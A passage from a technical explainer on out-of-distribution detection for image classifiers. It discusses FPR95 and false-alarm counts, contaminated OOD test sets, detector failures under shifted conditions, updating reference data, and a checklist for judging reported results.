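| 1,000 | 651 | 450 | 59% |

A better score can't raise the share of correct alarms much while the threshold stays the same. A detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

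Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the number of false alarms to about 50. The detector would also catch fewer OOD inputs, and FPR95 doesn't show how many fewer, so the developer has to measure detection at the new threshold. Such a strict threshold also needs more calibration data. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 0.5%, the true false-alarm rate could easily be as low as 0.2% or as high as 1%.

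The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person can check a rejected image in seconds, 495 false alarms may be acceptable, but they probably aren't if each alarm stops a machine.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

These calculations use the published FPR95 without correction, but many OOD test sets contain objects from the ID classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K. They left out unclear cases, which were at most 6.7% of any sample.

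| OOD test set | Images that show an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class in the test set overlaps with a known class, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, known objects appear by accident, like the zebras among the striped patterns in Textures.

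When an OOD test set contains images that are really ID, a detector that correctly accepts them scores worse. Suppose a perfect detector accepts 95% of ID images and no others. On Species, where 57% of the images are really ID, its measured FPR95 would be about 54%. Better networks can lose the most, because they recognise more of the known objects. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

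The errors can also hide differences between detectors. When the researchers removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance but only 25.6% for softmax confidence. They built NINCO to avoid this problem. Many papers still include SSB-hard and Textures in their five-set averages, including the 34.9% above, so Müller and Hein also report NINCO results separately.

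### Tuning, averages and single backbones

Test results are too optimistic if the developer chose the settings using the same kind of OOD data as in the test, as Lee and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide separate validation images whose classes don't appear in the test sets. But for ImageNet, these images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, so settings tuned on them may suit that test set better than the other four.

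An average can hide a complete failure on near-OOD inputs. In Müller and Hein's tests of plain Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B, the mean FPR95 of 41.6% combines 3.5% on iNaturalist's plants with 81.4% on SSB-hard, where the detector is only slightly better than guessing. (Contamination explains only part of the high figure, since the result on NINCO was poor too.)

Results for a whole dataset can also hide failures on single classes. The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which ImageNet classifiers often confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of donuts and 73% of chicken quesadillas. These images contain enough information to tell the classes apart. A transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, identified 92% of the fur seals.

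A detector that does well on one backbone can fail on most others. ASH changes the feature vector before computing a score from the logits. It had the lowest FPR95 of the 16 detectors that Müller and Hein tried on their contrastively trained ResNet50, at 40.6%, but its average over all 44 networks was 90.7%, the worst of the 16. Someone who tested only that ResNet50 would have chosen the wrong method for almost any other network.

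### Known classes under changed conditions

All these tests measure whether a detector rejects new classes. In use, images of known classes also vary, with new lighting, scanners or styles. A full-spectrum test adds such images to the ID test set, so a detector has to accept a blurry photo of a dog and still reject an unfamiliar animal. Zhang and colleagues found this a significant challenge for every method they tested. Training with data augmentation, which alters the training images, helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

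*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) measured how much detectors react to each kind of shift. It compared its own test set, designed to test semantic shift alone, with three sets that show known classes in changed form: ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The new classes in ImageNet-OOD are the OOD inputs, and all images of known classes count as ID.

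| Score | Ordinary photographs of known classes | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

Values below 50 mean that changed images of known classes usually score as more unfamiliar than photographs of new classes. With Mahalanobis distance, this happens for about 69% of the pairs that include a sketch. Softmax confidence also fails, but less badly.

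The sketches might differ more from the training photographs than the new classes do. To test this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained on other photographs without labels, to measure how far each image was from the nearest ImageNet image. They compared groups of renditions and new classes at similar distances. ViM and energy still reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes.

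A small change to an image can have a large effect on how familiar a detector rates it. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%, and the prediction remained correct. ViM had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

The researchers also ran detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. These networks had learned nothing about any class, so detectors based on them should do no better than guessing, and on ImageNet-OOD they did not. But the detectors consistently flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and scored noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary ones, so part of a detector's score on blurred or noisy images does not depend on what the network has learned.

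The weak results for Mahalanobis distance on ordinary photographs may be partly due to the networks tested. All 13 were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The study didn't include Mahalanobis++ or the large pretrained transformers on which distances work best, so it is unclear how much better either would do on sketches.

More recent studies still find the problem. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests known and new classes under the same shift, such as a change in the weather, and finds that detectors that rely on the training distribution drop to an AUROC of about 0.5. In full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a version of ASH did best among several methods that modify a network's activations. That result may not carry over to other backbones, since ASH did badly on most of Müller and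 Hein's networks.

### When such an alarm is useful

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject an input from a known class that appears in a new form. Zhang and colleagues count the rejection as an error. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag such inputs because the network's output may be unreliable. Li and colleagues think that building models that cope with such changes deserves more attention than detecting them.

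For a particular system, the developer can find out whether alarms on changed inputs are useful by checking the classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the detector rejects 40% of its images. Experts can label 200 of the rejected images. If the classifier is right as often as on images from the old scanner, the alarms waste time and the developer should add images from the new scanner to the calibration data. If its accuracy has dropped from 95% to 70%, the alarms are useful and the classifier needs retraining. The experts should also label some accepted images, because the detector may accept the ones that the classifier gets wrong.

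Yang and colleagues tested whether scores predict the classifier's mistakes, counting every new class as a mistake. With sketches of known classes and photographs of new ones, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 76.8%. Mahalanobis distance had 51.0%, where 50% is chance, so a large distance on those networks was almost no evidence that the classifier was wrong. A system that needs to catch both new classes and mistakes on known ones may need two scores with separate thresholds.

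The number of alarms can also be informative when individual alarms aren't. If a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects 120 of 1,000 inputs instead of about 50, something has probably changed, though it may be the camera rather than the objects. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recommends identifying the type of shift, because noisy images may need denoising while a new class needs new labels.

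### Updating the reference data

Adding recent inputs to the reference data can stop false alarms after a harmless change, but it can also make the detector accept inputs it should catch. Suppose a class has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on one feature, and a new species appears at 5. Its squared distance is 25, far above the threshold of 3.84 that accepts 95% of the class.

Suppose the developer refits the Gaussian to recent images without checking their labels, and 10% of them show the new species. The mean moves to 0.5 and the variance rises to 3.25, so the squared distance of the new species falls to 6.2. With a 30% share, the mean is 1.5, the variance is 6.25 and the squared distance is only 1.96, so the detector accepts the new species as an ordinary member of the class. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 50 can also accept the species once it has stored 50 similar images of it.

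Raising the threshold whenever alarms become more frequent has much the same effect. It is safer to add only inputs whose labels a person has confirmed, and to keep a fixed set of OOD examples to test the detector after every update.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* uses one prototype for ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, and updates both automatically with each batch. The detector separates the two groups along the line between the prototypes. The paper reports that this lowers FPR95 by 40 points on changed images and 19 points on ordinary ones. The method is designed for batches that mix known and new classes, so it needs separate testing on streams where new classes are rare.

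### Inputs designed to evade the detector

Tests with natural images are weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who changes images on purpose. Early claims that detectors could catch adversarial examples weakened when researchers assumed the attacker knew the detector. Such an attacker can search for an image that both fools the classifier and stays below the threshold. The *Information-Theoretic Framework* counts adversarial changes among the hardest cases for post-hoc detectors. A developer who expects attacks should test against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector rather than rely on a high AUROC against fixed adversarial images.

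### Checking a reported result

- **Threshold data:** How many ID inputs set the threshold, and were they new to both the network and the detector?
- **Tuning:** Which OOD data helped to choose the layer, the number of neighbours or any other setting?
- **Test images:** Has anyone looked for known objects in the OOD sets?
- **Breakdown:** Are there separate results for near-OOD sets and for the hardest classes?
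- **Backbones:** Does the method work on several networks, including one like yours?
- **Baselines:** Does it beat softmax confidence and Mahalanobis++ on the same network?
- **Changed conditions:** How many known objects does it reject under new lighting or on a new device, and is the classifier still right about them?
- **Simple failures:** Does it reject black images and noise?
- **Cause of errors:** Can a linear classifier separate the missed inputs from ID inputs using the same features?
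- **Workload:** How many false alarms would it raise per day, and how many real ones, if OOD inputs are as rare as you expect?
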